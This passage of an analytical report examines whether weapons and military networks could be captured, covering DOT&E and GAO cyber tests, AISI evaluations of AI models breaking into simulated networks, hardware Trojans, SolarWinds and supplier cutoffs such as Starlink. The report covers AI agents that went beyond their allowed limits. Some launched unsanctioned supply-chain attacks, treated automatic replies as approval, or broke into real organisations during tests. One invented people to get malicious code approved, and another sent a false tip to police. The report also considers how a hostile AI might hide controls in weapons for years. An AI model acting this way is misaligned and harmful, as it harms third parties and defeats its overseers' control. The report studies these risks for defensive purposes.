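The most recent figures look better. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), 6 of the 12 systems that the office assessed for survivability passed, compared with 40 of 132, or 30 percent, over the previous nine years. Four failed and two passed in part, mainly because of cyber weaknesses. But with only 12 systems, six or more would pass about one time in eight by chance even if the true pass rate were still 30 percent. "Survivability" also covers threats such as missiles and jamming, and DOT&E oversees payroll and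 medical software as well as weapons, so the pass rate only partly reflects how well weapons resist hackers.

The same report lists networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers, and recommends more trained red teams. GAO is worried about staff cuts at DOT&E, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, and those cuts could make the next figures harder to trust. The safest conclusion is that American systems have become somewhat harder to break into, but that competent testers still get into many of them.

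### From one system to a fleet

The two testers in GAO's fastest case would have needed a hundred days to attack a hundred different systems at the same pace, which would have given the defenders plenty of time to notice. A hundred such pairs could do it in a day. An AI that could run many copies of itself, each as good as the testers, might therefore remove the shortage of skilled labor that now protects a large arsenal. Attacking weapons that share software would take even less work.

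But most of those hundred systems would probably be harder to break into than GAO's fastest case. Fielded weapons should have fewer of the security flaws that testers find in development, and an attacker might not get the access and design information that testers do. The attacks would also have to succeed at nearly the same time, because once one destroyer stopped responding to its captain's commands, every other captain in the fleet would have a reason to cut data links and switch to manual control.

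How well crews would do this is uncertain. In one of GAO's cases, operators spotted the intruders and tried to block them, but the testers easily got around the block. In another, the operators could not restore their system without outside help. These are bad signs for the defense, but both cases were contests over computers. GAO doesn't describe any test in which a crew tried to take a weapon back by cutting its power or working it by hand. The public results also don't show testers defeating the codes and two-person rules that guard the most dangerous weapons.

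In a better test, a skilled red team would have several months to prepare and would attack many units of a weapon already in service, and the crews would be free to respond however they liked. As a step toward this, DOT&E has recommended that every major exercise include fighting through a cyberattack as an objective, instead of setting the attack aside so that training can continue.

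## How well can AI systems break into defended networks?

The testers who got into American weapons were small teams of people. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests whether AI models can do similar work without human help. It mainly tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. AISI builds simulated networks, gives a model an objective and some initial access, and counts how often the model achieves the objective. Since April 2026, models have succeeded on three of these networks, none of which had human defenders.

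### "The Last Ones"

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small company. An agent, meaning an AI model that can run commands and act on the results over many steps, has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attack has 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones, so evaluators can measure how far an agent got even if it failed. AISI estimates the whole attack would take people 20 hours.

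Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April it completed 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version completed 6 of 10 by May, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, though luck could explain part of that rise because each version had only ten attempts. The same post reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 attempts, while Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives an earlier result of 2 in 10. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's spending limit, so a higher limit would probably have helped.

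The network was an easy target in other ways. It had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the agents started with access to it and faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself.

### Industrial control systems

A weapon's computers control physical machinery, so they are more like a factory's computers than an office's. AISI's "Cooling Tower" test simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run industrial equipment. Mythos Preview failed the test in April, but it got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so the failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack the industrial ones. The newer version completed the test in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish it.

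This is probably the closest public result to an AI attack on a weapon, but it isn't very close. AISI describes both networks as small and undefended. Models can also learn about industrial equipment from manuals and textbooks, but much less is public about the computer in a missile battery. Stuxnet's makers needed unusually detailed knowledge of one plant, and an AI attacking a weapon would need to obtain similar knowledge of its target.

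### A harder network, and the people missing from it

AISI then spent five months developing a network meant to stay useful as a test for longer. The network, Zero Energy, simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research zones. An American security company helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The builders did not deliberately leave a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the research zone in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

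GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's hardened cyber range in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all 12 runs about one time in twenty, so these results don't show that either model would always succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to remain a challenge for much longer, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*.

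These prices affect whether an attacker could go from attacking one system to attacking a fleet. At the median price, attacking a hundred similar networks at once would cost about $17,000, and about half of the attacks would finish within 16 hours.

But the test favored the models. AISI had disabled their safeguards against misuse and turned off one Windows protection, and a setup error placed them further inside the network than AISI intended, though still without login credentials. The network ran automated protection software, but no human or AI was watching for intruders or responding to them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the NCSC says the results don't show that a model could evade a capable security team, but he also says Zero Energy may be more secure than many real companies' networks.

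A security team helps only if it responds to intrusions. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reports that a red team of human attackers from CISA, the American civilian cyber defense agency, got into both a water facility and a government organization. The water facility quickly isolated the intruders and shut them out, but the government organization failed to act on its own security alerts. GAO found weapon operators ignoring alarms too. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of AI attackers now probably need active defenders, although defenders make a test more expensive and their skill affects the result.

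### OpenAI's Critical classification

OpenAI had already classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach that level. Under the company's rules, a model qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

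OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, in tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser into the computer running it and, separately, went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. In another test, on 20 recently disclosed flaws, it found and used two previously unknown ones. These examples cover browser software and an operating system, which is narrower than "many" critical systems. The classification is also OpenAI's own judgment, though Astra's later success on Zero Energy makes it more believable. The findings matter to armed forces because headquarters run much of their software on ordinary computers, but OpenAI doesn't describe a test on any weapon.

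### Attacks that nobody requested

A model that can break into networks is more dangerous if it does so without permission. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) described tests in which models had to complete a cybersecurity evaluation and could choose to attack targets outside it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people will install, in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

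Other AI models simulated the whole environment, so no real system was at risk, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such behavior. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first, got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated that as approval. AISI warns that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. If so, the 29.2 percent figure could be too high or too low for other settings.

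OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. Both results could be right, since the forbidden targets in OpenAI's tests were different from those in the other tests. OpenAI modeled its test on an incident in July and trained Astra to stay within its authorized scope, so Astra may have learned to avoid that failure without learning to avoid similar ones.

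### The 2026 incidents

In that July incident, agents taking part in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

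Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. According to Help Net Security, a mistake had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet, while the models' instructions described an offline simulation. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had broken into the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal and opened public and non-public files. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga. The piece also lists US State Department forms among the systems that agents reached. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's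 agents had "probed" US government sites, which may mean much less than breaking in.

AISI also had an incident, which its *Incident Report* describes in more detail than most. Over four days in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press for the code's approval, but the project's human maintainer refused it. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system and stopped everything within an hour of the alert. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they had not escaped. OpenAI notes that the instructions named some systems as off-limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

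TechRadar counts roughly 30 such cases disclosed by four companies between July and October. About half reached an outside party. No weapon or classified military network is among the named victims, though several companies remain unnamed. Where investigators have described the motive, the agents were trying to complete a test, and there is no sign they were seeking power.

Their developers were often slow to notice, which matters more for capturing armed forces. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. In this small case, an AI gave false information to people with weapons without anyone having to break into a police computer.

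### The case for the defense

The same models can find flaws for software developers, who can fix them before an attacker uses them. Mythos Preview has already found thousands of serious flaws, according to *A new frontier in artificial intelligence* by New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC NZ. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, which AISI wrote with the NCSC, adds that AI can help detect intruders and automate the response.

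Defenders also control the network. They can inspect its code, change its layout, watch every machine and disconnect any of them, while an intruder has to work with whatever it finds. They may also get the best tools first, since OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. But this head start may be short, because AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier.

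Armed forces are badly placed to use this advantage quickly. The NCSC's Haigh advises organizations to fix flaws within hours, but GAO found weapon programs that had not fixed flaws they already knew about. A speaker quoted in MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Feds to Adapt Zero Trust to Protect Critical Infrastructure* says that older industrial equipment often lacks the computing power to run modern protections, and that an automatic repair could interrupt something essential, such as a base's clean water. Weapons probably have both problems. Alex Hornberger, an official at the agency that runs the Pentagon's shared networks, says "I can't protect everything at this point" in MeriTalk's *DISA Official Urges Shift in Cyber Defense as AI Accelerates Threats*. He wants to automate routine work and limit what an intruder can do after getting in.

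If both sides have comparable tools, the advantage could shift to areas where people still make a difference. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, names niche skills, insider threats and operations that combine computers with physical equipment. Insiders and physical equipment are both central to capturing a weapon.

### Classified networks, weapons and nuclear command

No one has publicly tested a frontier model against a classified military network, a weapon system or NC3, though governments may have done so in secret. AISI's results also don't cover every leading model. In September, AISI said that no organization outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

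Evidence about company networks applies best to unclassified military networks, because the two are similar. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. An AI that got into unclassified military networks could plausibly delay a deployment, but it would not gain command of the force.

Classified networks are harder to judge. Zero Energy kept all its computers on site and had no internet connection during the tests, which is unusual for a company but normal for a classified network. The models also started inside Zero Energy's network, roughly where an intruder would be after crossing an air gap. But they could send commands throughout each run. An air gap would make that very hard unless a model was already running on the inside, which is one reason military adoption of these models matters.

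There is little evidence beyond Cooling Tower on whether AI systems could break into weapons. Unfamiliar equipment may protect weapons less than it used to, since both Astra models experimented with systems they did not know and built their own tools. But the models could fail repeatedly without anyone reacting, which is much less likely with a weapon that has an alert crew. The tests are least informative about nuclear forces, because none of them included launch codes or a crew.

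## Can weapons be compromised before they are delivered?

An attacker who can't break into a weapon in service might get at its parts or software while a supplier is still making them. This could cause three different problems. A counterfeit part is a cheap or used part disguised and sold for profit, and it usually does harm by breaking. A sabotaged part works normally until an enemy makes it fail or explode. A part with a hidden means of control lets an outsider command the weapon. Counterfeiting and sabotage can disable a force, but to capture a force this way, an attacker would need parts that accept commands. Some suppliers also openly keep control over products they have delivered, which is a separate problem because the buyer can know about it in advance.

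### Counterfeit parts

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2012) spent a year investigating counterfeit electronics in American weapons. It found about 1,800 cases, involving more than a million suspect parts from over 650 companies. Investigators traced well over 100 of these cases through the supply chain, and more than 70 percent of the parts they traced came from China.

The mission computers of THAAD missiles contained suspect parts, and the Missile Defense Agency said that if the parts had failed, the missile probably would have too. Other suspect parts, used in filters for a Navy helicopter, had changed hands five times before the filters' maker bought them. Neither the Pentagon nor the contractor Raytheon knew that they came from a company in Shenzhen. A Chinese supplier also picked 18 sample chips for testing and, after those passed, sold more than ten thousand others that nobody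 was required to test independently.

The committee's conclusions concern reliability and safety and describe no part that took commands from outside. One witness had seen Chinese sidewalks covered with components stripped from discarded electronics. Someone who sells such parts by the thousand seldom knows which weapons they will end up in, so the parts would be a poor way to seize a weapon. But the weak checks that let them through could also let through a saboteur's parts. Companies apparently never reported most of the 1,800 cases to the Pentagon or the police.

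In a more recent case, Onur Aksoy, a Florida businessman, imported tens of thousands of old or low-quality network devices from China and Hong Kong that counterfeiters had disguised as new Cisco equipment. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024), investigators found his devices in classified information systems and in platforms supporting F-15, F-18 and F-22 fighters, Apache helicopters and B-52 bombers. Those platforms included flight simulators, so the devices were not necessarily aboard the aircraft.

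To make money, the counterfeiters had added pirated software and components that defeated Cisco's checks for genuine hardware. Equipment altered by strangers was therefore running inside classified systems. Prosecutors said the devices often failed, but did not claim that anyone controlled them remotely.

### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a hidden, malicious change to a chip or circuit. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) divides it into a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then takes. The trigger might be an unusual combination of signals at one moment or a particular series of events. According to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (2025), the payload might leak data, stop the chip from working or override its controls. Of these, only an override could help someone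 direct a weapon.

Testing can miss a Trojan because testers feed the chip a limited number of inputs and check the outputs, and the Trojan does nothing until its trigger occurs. Suppose the trigger is one particular 64-bit number. There are about 18 billion billion such numbers, so a tester who tried a billion of them every second could need up to 585 years to find the trigger.

Inspectors can also look at the chip itself. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a test in which researchers compared electron microscope images of four chips with their design files. They could not alter finished chips, so a colleague secretly altered the design files, and the team looked for mismatches. They found 37 of 40 changes and raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million circuit cells. The three missed changes were all on the chip with the smallest features,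 where a speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells.

The result is encouraging, but the method requires thousands of images and chemical and mechanical preparation that a chip bound for a weapon would probably not survive, so a buyer could only check samples. Inspectors also need a design file they trust. *TroLL* (2023) describes the tools for reconstructing a chip's design as a few generations behind the newest chips, so testing is the most practical method for them. Inspection should work better for the older chips that many weapons use.

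Researchers have built working Trojans. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) argued in *A2* that the cost of making advanced chips forces most designers to trust another company's factory, often overseas. They had a processor made with a tiny malicious circuit of the kind a factory worker could add. The circuit let a program already running on the processor gain privileges it should not have had, and ordinary digital checks did not detect the circuit. An attacker would still have to get such a program onto the weapon's computer.

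Nobody appears to have used this approach outside the laboratory, according to Communications of the ACM. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, looked hard for evidence that malicious hardware had degraded Air Force weapons, but could not confirm a single case. They also found that Air Force investigators had too few qualified people watching the supply chain, which weakens this result as evidence of safety. In 2017 the Defense Science Board warned that current weapons might already contain backdoors, which are hidden ways in. According to CyberScoop, the board found that almost all of these weapons had been developed and fielded without formal plans to keep malicious components out, but it did not think the Pentagon could afford its own chip factory.

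### The dispute over the ProASIC3

The best-known claim of a backdoor in a military chip dates from May 2012 and concerned the ProASIC3, a chip that customers program themselves. Its maker, Actel, had been bought by the American company Microsemi. In *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, Skorobogatov writes that he and his colleagues at Cambridge found a backdoor in the silicon and extracted its secret key. He says that anyone with the key could disable the chip's security, reprogram the chip or permanently damage it, and that no patch could fix chips already in use.

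SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip*, whose headline wrongly calls Microsemi Chinese, quotes the company as saying there is "no designed feature that would enable the circumvention of the user security". Microsemi said it disabled its internal test facility before shipping and that only a customer's passcode could open it. It also said it could not check the researchers' claim because they had not shared details of their equipment. Skorobogatov later wrote that Microsemi had reviewed the findings with his team and confirmed that the feature was a factory test interface.

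Errata Security (2012) suggested that both sides could be right. The chip may have had several levels of security, including a higher one that customers did not know about and had left on a default key. This seems the most likely explanation, though it is still a guess. Both sides had a commercial interest, since the researchers were marketing their scanning technique and Microsemi was defending a product. Despite many headlines at the time, the researchers say they never accused China of planting anything.

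The researchers had to connect their equipment physically to the chip's pins. An attacker who can do that to a chip inside a weapon already has the weapon, or at least a helper next to it. The feature could seriously endanger secrets stored on a captured or stolen device, but it would not let someone far away command a fleet.

### The pager attack in Lebanon

On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers belonging to members of Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, exploded. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed about 30 people, including two children, and injured around 3,000. Israel's prime minister later acknowledged approving the operation, making it the clearest confirmed case of a state compromising an armed group's equipment before delivery.

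Two retired agents of Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, described the preparations in CBS News' *Israel's spy agency, Mossad, spent years orchestrating Hezbollah walkie-talkie, pager plots*. Work on the walkie-talkies began more than a decade before the attack. Mossad made the explosive batteries for the walkie-talkies in its own facility, and Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 of them through front companies. The pagers took about two years. Mossad set up shell companies, including one in Hungary, to get a license from Gold Apollo, the Taiwanese firm whose pagers Hezbollah was already buying. It manufactured the pagers itself, promoted them with fake advertisements and hired the saleswoman Hezbollah knew, without telling her who she was working for. By September 2024, Hezbollah members carried about 5,000 of the pagers.

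The agents wore masks, used false names and had good reason to make their service look impressive, so they may have embellished some details. They also said that Mossad set off the pagers when it did because Hezbollah might have been growing suspicious.

Mossad blew up the devices because it could do almost nothing else with them. A pager has no engine or gun to direct, and according to the agents, these pagers could not track their owners. Detonating the explosive took only one signal, which the pager could already receive. Directing a missile battery through a hidden part would be far harder, because the part would have to work with the battery's other computers and keep receiving orders without disabling the battery. Hezbollah's equipment was also unusually easy to replace with complete copies, which nobody could secretly do with a US Navy destroyer.

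### SolarWinds and the Pentagon's new software rules

Software is easier to alter than hardware, and one altered copy can reach thousands of customers. In 2020 intruders whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, which carried the company's valid digital signature because the intruders had changed the program while SolarWinds was assembling it. They had first entered the company's systems in September 2019, but the security firm FireEye did not discover the operation until December 2020.

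American officials later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies in which the intruders had gone further, well under 1 percent of those that installed the updates. The intruders are known to have used this access for spying. Going further took work for each target and increased the risk of discovery. Many copies of an AI could do that work, but they would not reduce the risk. Orion also ran on networks that could contact outside servers, whereas an isolated weapon can't contact them.

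New Pentagon rules address both tampering of this kind and code written by AI. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September. (The Trump administration prefers this name for the Defense Department, according to Harper (2026), *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.) The instruction requires a list of each program's components and a verifiable record of where the software came from and how it was built. A sound record might have exposed the change to Orion, which a review of SolarWinds' source code would probably have missed.

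The instruction treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and makes developers fully accountable for it. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. All other AI-generated code must also go through review and security testing, but the instruction does not require a person to do it. Whether a person has to review a change therefore depends on who decides which functions are critical. Orion, for example, was a network monitoring tool and might not have seemed critical to everyone. The rules don't cover research and prototypes until they move into acquisition or use.

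The same instruction encourages developers to use AI and to reuse code across the department. As the volume of AI-written code grows, reviewers who have approved many harmless changes may read new ones less closely and fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence or their own judgment.

### What a hostile AI would need

To plant hidden controls in weapons, an AI would have to start years before it could use them. Mossad needed about two years to booby-trap a pager, and a new chip can take much longer to get from design into a weapon in service. Developers replace frontier models within months, so a hostile model would have to survive in secret for years or plant the controls for a successor that might not share its aims. But weapons stay in service for a long time, and the Defense Science Board found that their configurations typically stay unchanged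 for very long periods, so hidden controls might remain in place for decades.

The trigger would also have to work in the field. A preset date can make every radar fail on the same morning, but directing weapons would take new instructions, which would have to get through whatever encryption and message checks the weapons use. A compromised part's function also limits what an attacker can do with it, so a fuel gauge can be used to ground an aircraft but not to choose its target.

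Maintaining secrecy might be the hardest part. Because a force's equipment is so varied, the AI would need many separate operations, and the discovery of one would start a search for the others. Hezbollah may have been getting suspicious of even a single product. But the Senate committee's findings suggest that many suppliers neither check carefully nor report what they find.

### AI-designed chips and AI-written code

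If AI systems design the chips and write the code, a hostile one would not need front companies. Google says it already uses AI to arrange parts of its processors, though arranging circuits is a narrower job than deciding what they do. An AI that decided what the circuits do could put a Trojan in the original design. The Bochum team's method would miss it, because the chip would match its design file. *TroLL* points out that testing also applies to changes made by design tools and rogue designers, so testing could still catch the Trojan, but a well-hidden trigger would be as hard to find as before.

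AI-written code could also make secrecy much less of a problem for an attacker. If dozens of contractors used the same model, its copies could make similar changes at all of them without recruiting anyone. Someone who had poisoned the model could get the same result even if the model had no aims of its own. AISI's simulations and its July incident give a little evidence that models might attempt supply-chain attacks without being asked. In July, a human maintainer refused the malicious code, which lends some support to the Pentagon's review rule.

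Even if an AI model writes the code, a hidden function in a missile battery still needs a trigger signal that can reach it. The model would also need information about what its code was for and how it connected to the rest of the weapon. The Pentagon's instruction forbids developers to put non-public code into AI services that the Pentagon has not approved or that run outside its own systems. This keeps details of weapons away from outside models, but the approved models that write the code still receive them.

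Defenders can also use AI to check designs and code. Ideally, the checking model would be different from the one that wrote them, although this helps only if the two would not make or conceal the same changes. The instruction also requires a record of which models and versions helped produce each program. If someone found a hidden change in one weapon's software before anyone triggered it, investigators could use that record to find every other program the same model had worked on.

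## Can a supplier switch off or steer a weapon in the field?

There are several public cases of suppliers cutting weapons off or making them less effective, but none of a supplier aiming a customer's weapon. Modern weapons often need a satellite service, fresh data or spare parts from a company or government abroad. A supplier can make a weapon work badly by withholding these, without hiding a device in it. The best public evidence comes from Ukraine's use of the Starlink satellite network and from a dispute over the F-35 fighter.

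### What a supplier can withhold or change

The ways a supplier can interfere with a weapon differ in how fast they work and in whether they can do more than prevent its use. The times below are rough estimates.

| Lever | Time to take effect | What it can do beyond denying use |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a service, such as a satellite link | Seconds or minutes | Little, if the customer's own encryption protects the messages |
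| Geographic or speed limits on a service | Seconds or minutes | Allow some missions and prevent others |
| Mission data, which describes enemy defenses | Days to months, depending on how fast those defenses change | Mislead a crew, if the data is false |
| Software updates | Months or years if the supplier withholds them, but at once if the customer installs a harmful one | Change what the weapon does |
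| Spare parts | Weeks to months, depending on stocks | Nothing, unless someone has tampered with them |
| Licenses | At once for undelivered weapons, slowly for those in service | Forbid resale or certain uses, if the customer obeys |

Of these, only a software update could plausibly let a supplier direct a weapon, and the supplier would still need a way to send it orders afterward. The customer can also test an update before installing it, but SolarWinds' customers could do that too, and they installed the altered software.

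### Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 to 2025

SpaceX, the American company controlled by Elon Musk, runs Starlink. Ukraine's forces began using Starlink early in the war, after the cyberattack on Viasat's network, and soon depended on it for communications and drones.

The first dispute was over Starlink coverage of Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable its coverage there in September 2022 because he feared that a planned Ukrainian attack on Russian ships could lead to nuclear retaliation. Musk replied that Starlink had never covered Crimea and that he had refused a request to extend it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. In both versions, Musk denied Ukraine the service it wanted for an attack. Senator Jack Reed objected that no private citizen can "have the last word" on American national security, as Fortune (2023)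 reported.

A more serious allegation concerns the nearby Kherson region, which Ukraine was trying to retake that month. *Musk shuts down Starlink service as Ukraine reclaimed territory* (2025), a Reuters investigation reprinted by Daily Asian Age, cites three people familiar with the matter who said Musk told a senior engineer, Michael Nicolls, to cut coverage in Kherson and other areas around 30 September. Staff then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official said an attempt to surround Russian troops at the town of Beryslav failed as a result, though Ukraine later retook the town.

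SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not say what was wrong with it. A few months earlier, Musk had written, "We would never do such a thing." The loss of service is fairly well established, because news reports mentioned it at the time and people near the front described it to Reuters. Musk's order is less certain, because the claim comes from three unnamed sources. It is also unclear how long the cutoff lasted.

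On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed worldwide for about two and a half hours. Robert Brovdi, a Ukrainian drone commander, said it was down along the entire front. Michael Nicolls of SpaceX attributed the outage to a failure in the internal software that runs the network's core, and there is no sign that it was deliberate. Varied equipment did not protect against the outage, because a single software fault at SpaceX cut off many different units at once.

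### The 2026 restrictions

SpaceX openly restricted Starlink in February 2026, this time to help Ukraine. Russian troops had been using smuggled terminals, some mounted on attack drones. SpaceX and the Ukrainian government therefore set up a whitelist so that only registered terminals would work in Ukraine, according to *Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova and colleagues, 2026). Musk confirmed that the company had acted against unauthorized Russian use.

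Accounts differ on how much this hurt the Russian army. An adviser to Ukraine's defense minister said that Russian command and control had collapsed. But in the Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line*, one Ukrainian officer said that Russian assaults had slowed without stopping, and another had noticed no difference. The cutoff also disconnected some Ukrainian units.

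In October the restrictions hit Ukraine's own drones, which were using Starshield, a military version of Starlink that SpaceX provides under US government contracts. On 14 October the drones began losing their connections above 160 kilometers per hour. Ukraine had received no warning, and several missions failed, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). The limit fell to 60–80 kilometers per hour the next day and rose again a day later, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The drones could stay connected at full speed again from 24 October, but Ukrainian units reported that the limit of 160 kilometers per hour was back from 10 November.

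Ukraine's foreign minister said on 2 December that speed limits remained, while US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he had checked the system and it was functioning, according to Fakti.bg's *Starlink issue in Ukraine*. Both could be right, because a system can function and still cut off fast drones. SpaceX had denied in November that anything had changed, in a statement quoted by The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026). That denial is hard to believe because so many Ukrainian units have described the limits.

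Nobody has admitted ordering the limits on Starshield in Ukraine. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* cites two American officials and a Western one, who told Reuters that the October order came from inside the White House. Engadget's *Zelenskyy says Starshield has been slowed again, endangering Ukraine's defense* cites a later Wall Street Journal report that Musk had given the order himself. President Trump denied any role. Musk first said that the US government controlled Starshield, then accused Ukraine of breaking Starlink's terms of service by using the civilian system for lethal attacks.

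The speed limit delayed Ukraine's drones and also made them easier to shoot down. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that it halved the speed of some of the most-used drones. Ukraine's drones hit targets up to about 200 kilometers behind the front. A 200-kilometer flight takes 75 minutes at 160 kilometers per hour, compared with about 38 at twice the speed, so Russian air defenses have twice as long to shoot the drone down. The limit affects interceptor drones even more, because they can't catch Russian jet-powered drones that fly at up to 500 kilometers per hour.

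The limit also came close to steering Ukraine's campaign. By late November it applied only over Russian-occupied parts of Ukraine, according to a senior military source in the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories*. Whoever set it could therefore make strikes there harder without affecting flights over the rest of Ukraine. But Ukrainian crews still chose their targets, and nobody outside Ukraine could use the limit to redirect a drone against its pilot's wishes.

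### The March 2025 pause in American support

A government can also withhold help. The United States paused military aid to Ukraine on 3 March 2025 and had stopped sharing intelligence by 5 March. It resumed both on 11 March, after talks in Saudi Arabia. The pause made distant targets harder to find and gave Ukraine less warning of Russian attacks, but it didn't disable Ukraine's launchers or aircraft.

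The pause reportedly also stopped American work on the radar jammers carried by Ukraine's F-16 fighters. A US Air Force squadron had helped reprogram those jammers in 2024 to counter Russian radars. A jammer keeps working without such help, but it becomes less useful as the enemy changes its radars. The pause lasted only about a week, which was too short to show how quickly that would happen.

Washington can also restrict one form of support while continuing others. UA.News' *Sybiga Announced Speed Limits for Starlink in Ukraine* reports that in December 2026 Ukraine was still receiving American intelligence and the weapons it had paid for, even though Starlink's speed was limited.

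### Does the F-35 have a kill switch?

After the March 2025 pause, newspapers across Europe asked whether the United States could remotely disable the F-35s it had sold to its allies. TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* collects the replies. Belgium's defense chief, General Frederik Vansina, said his country had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defense department said that nobody could remotely control or block the jets. The Pentagon's F-35 program office said on 18 March that "there is no kill switch."

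No public evidence contradicts them, though independent researchers have had little chance to look for any. The security specialist Ken Munro points out in *Dutch defense chief claims F-35 could be "jailbroken like an iPhone"* (Thubron, 2026) that flaws in the F-35 are unlikely to become public because only governments can buy it.

Even without a kill switch, a supplier could gradually disable a weapon by withholding software updates, maintenance and spare parts. Stacie Pettyjohn, a defense analyst quoted in Breaking Defense's *No, there's no 'kill switch'* (2025), said that F-35s without software updates could still fly but would be much easier to shoot down, and that without American maintainers and spare parts they would not fly for long. Foreign air forces can't repair many of the jet's electronics, which come in sealed units that must go back to designated facilities. 1848.nl's *Schriftelijke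 reactie op het nieuwsbericht 'Problemen voor de F-35'* (2026), a letter from the Dutch government to its parliament, describes a "global spare part pool" that the program's members share instead of relying only on their own stocks.

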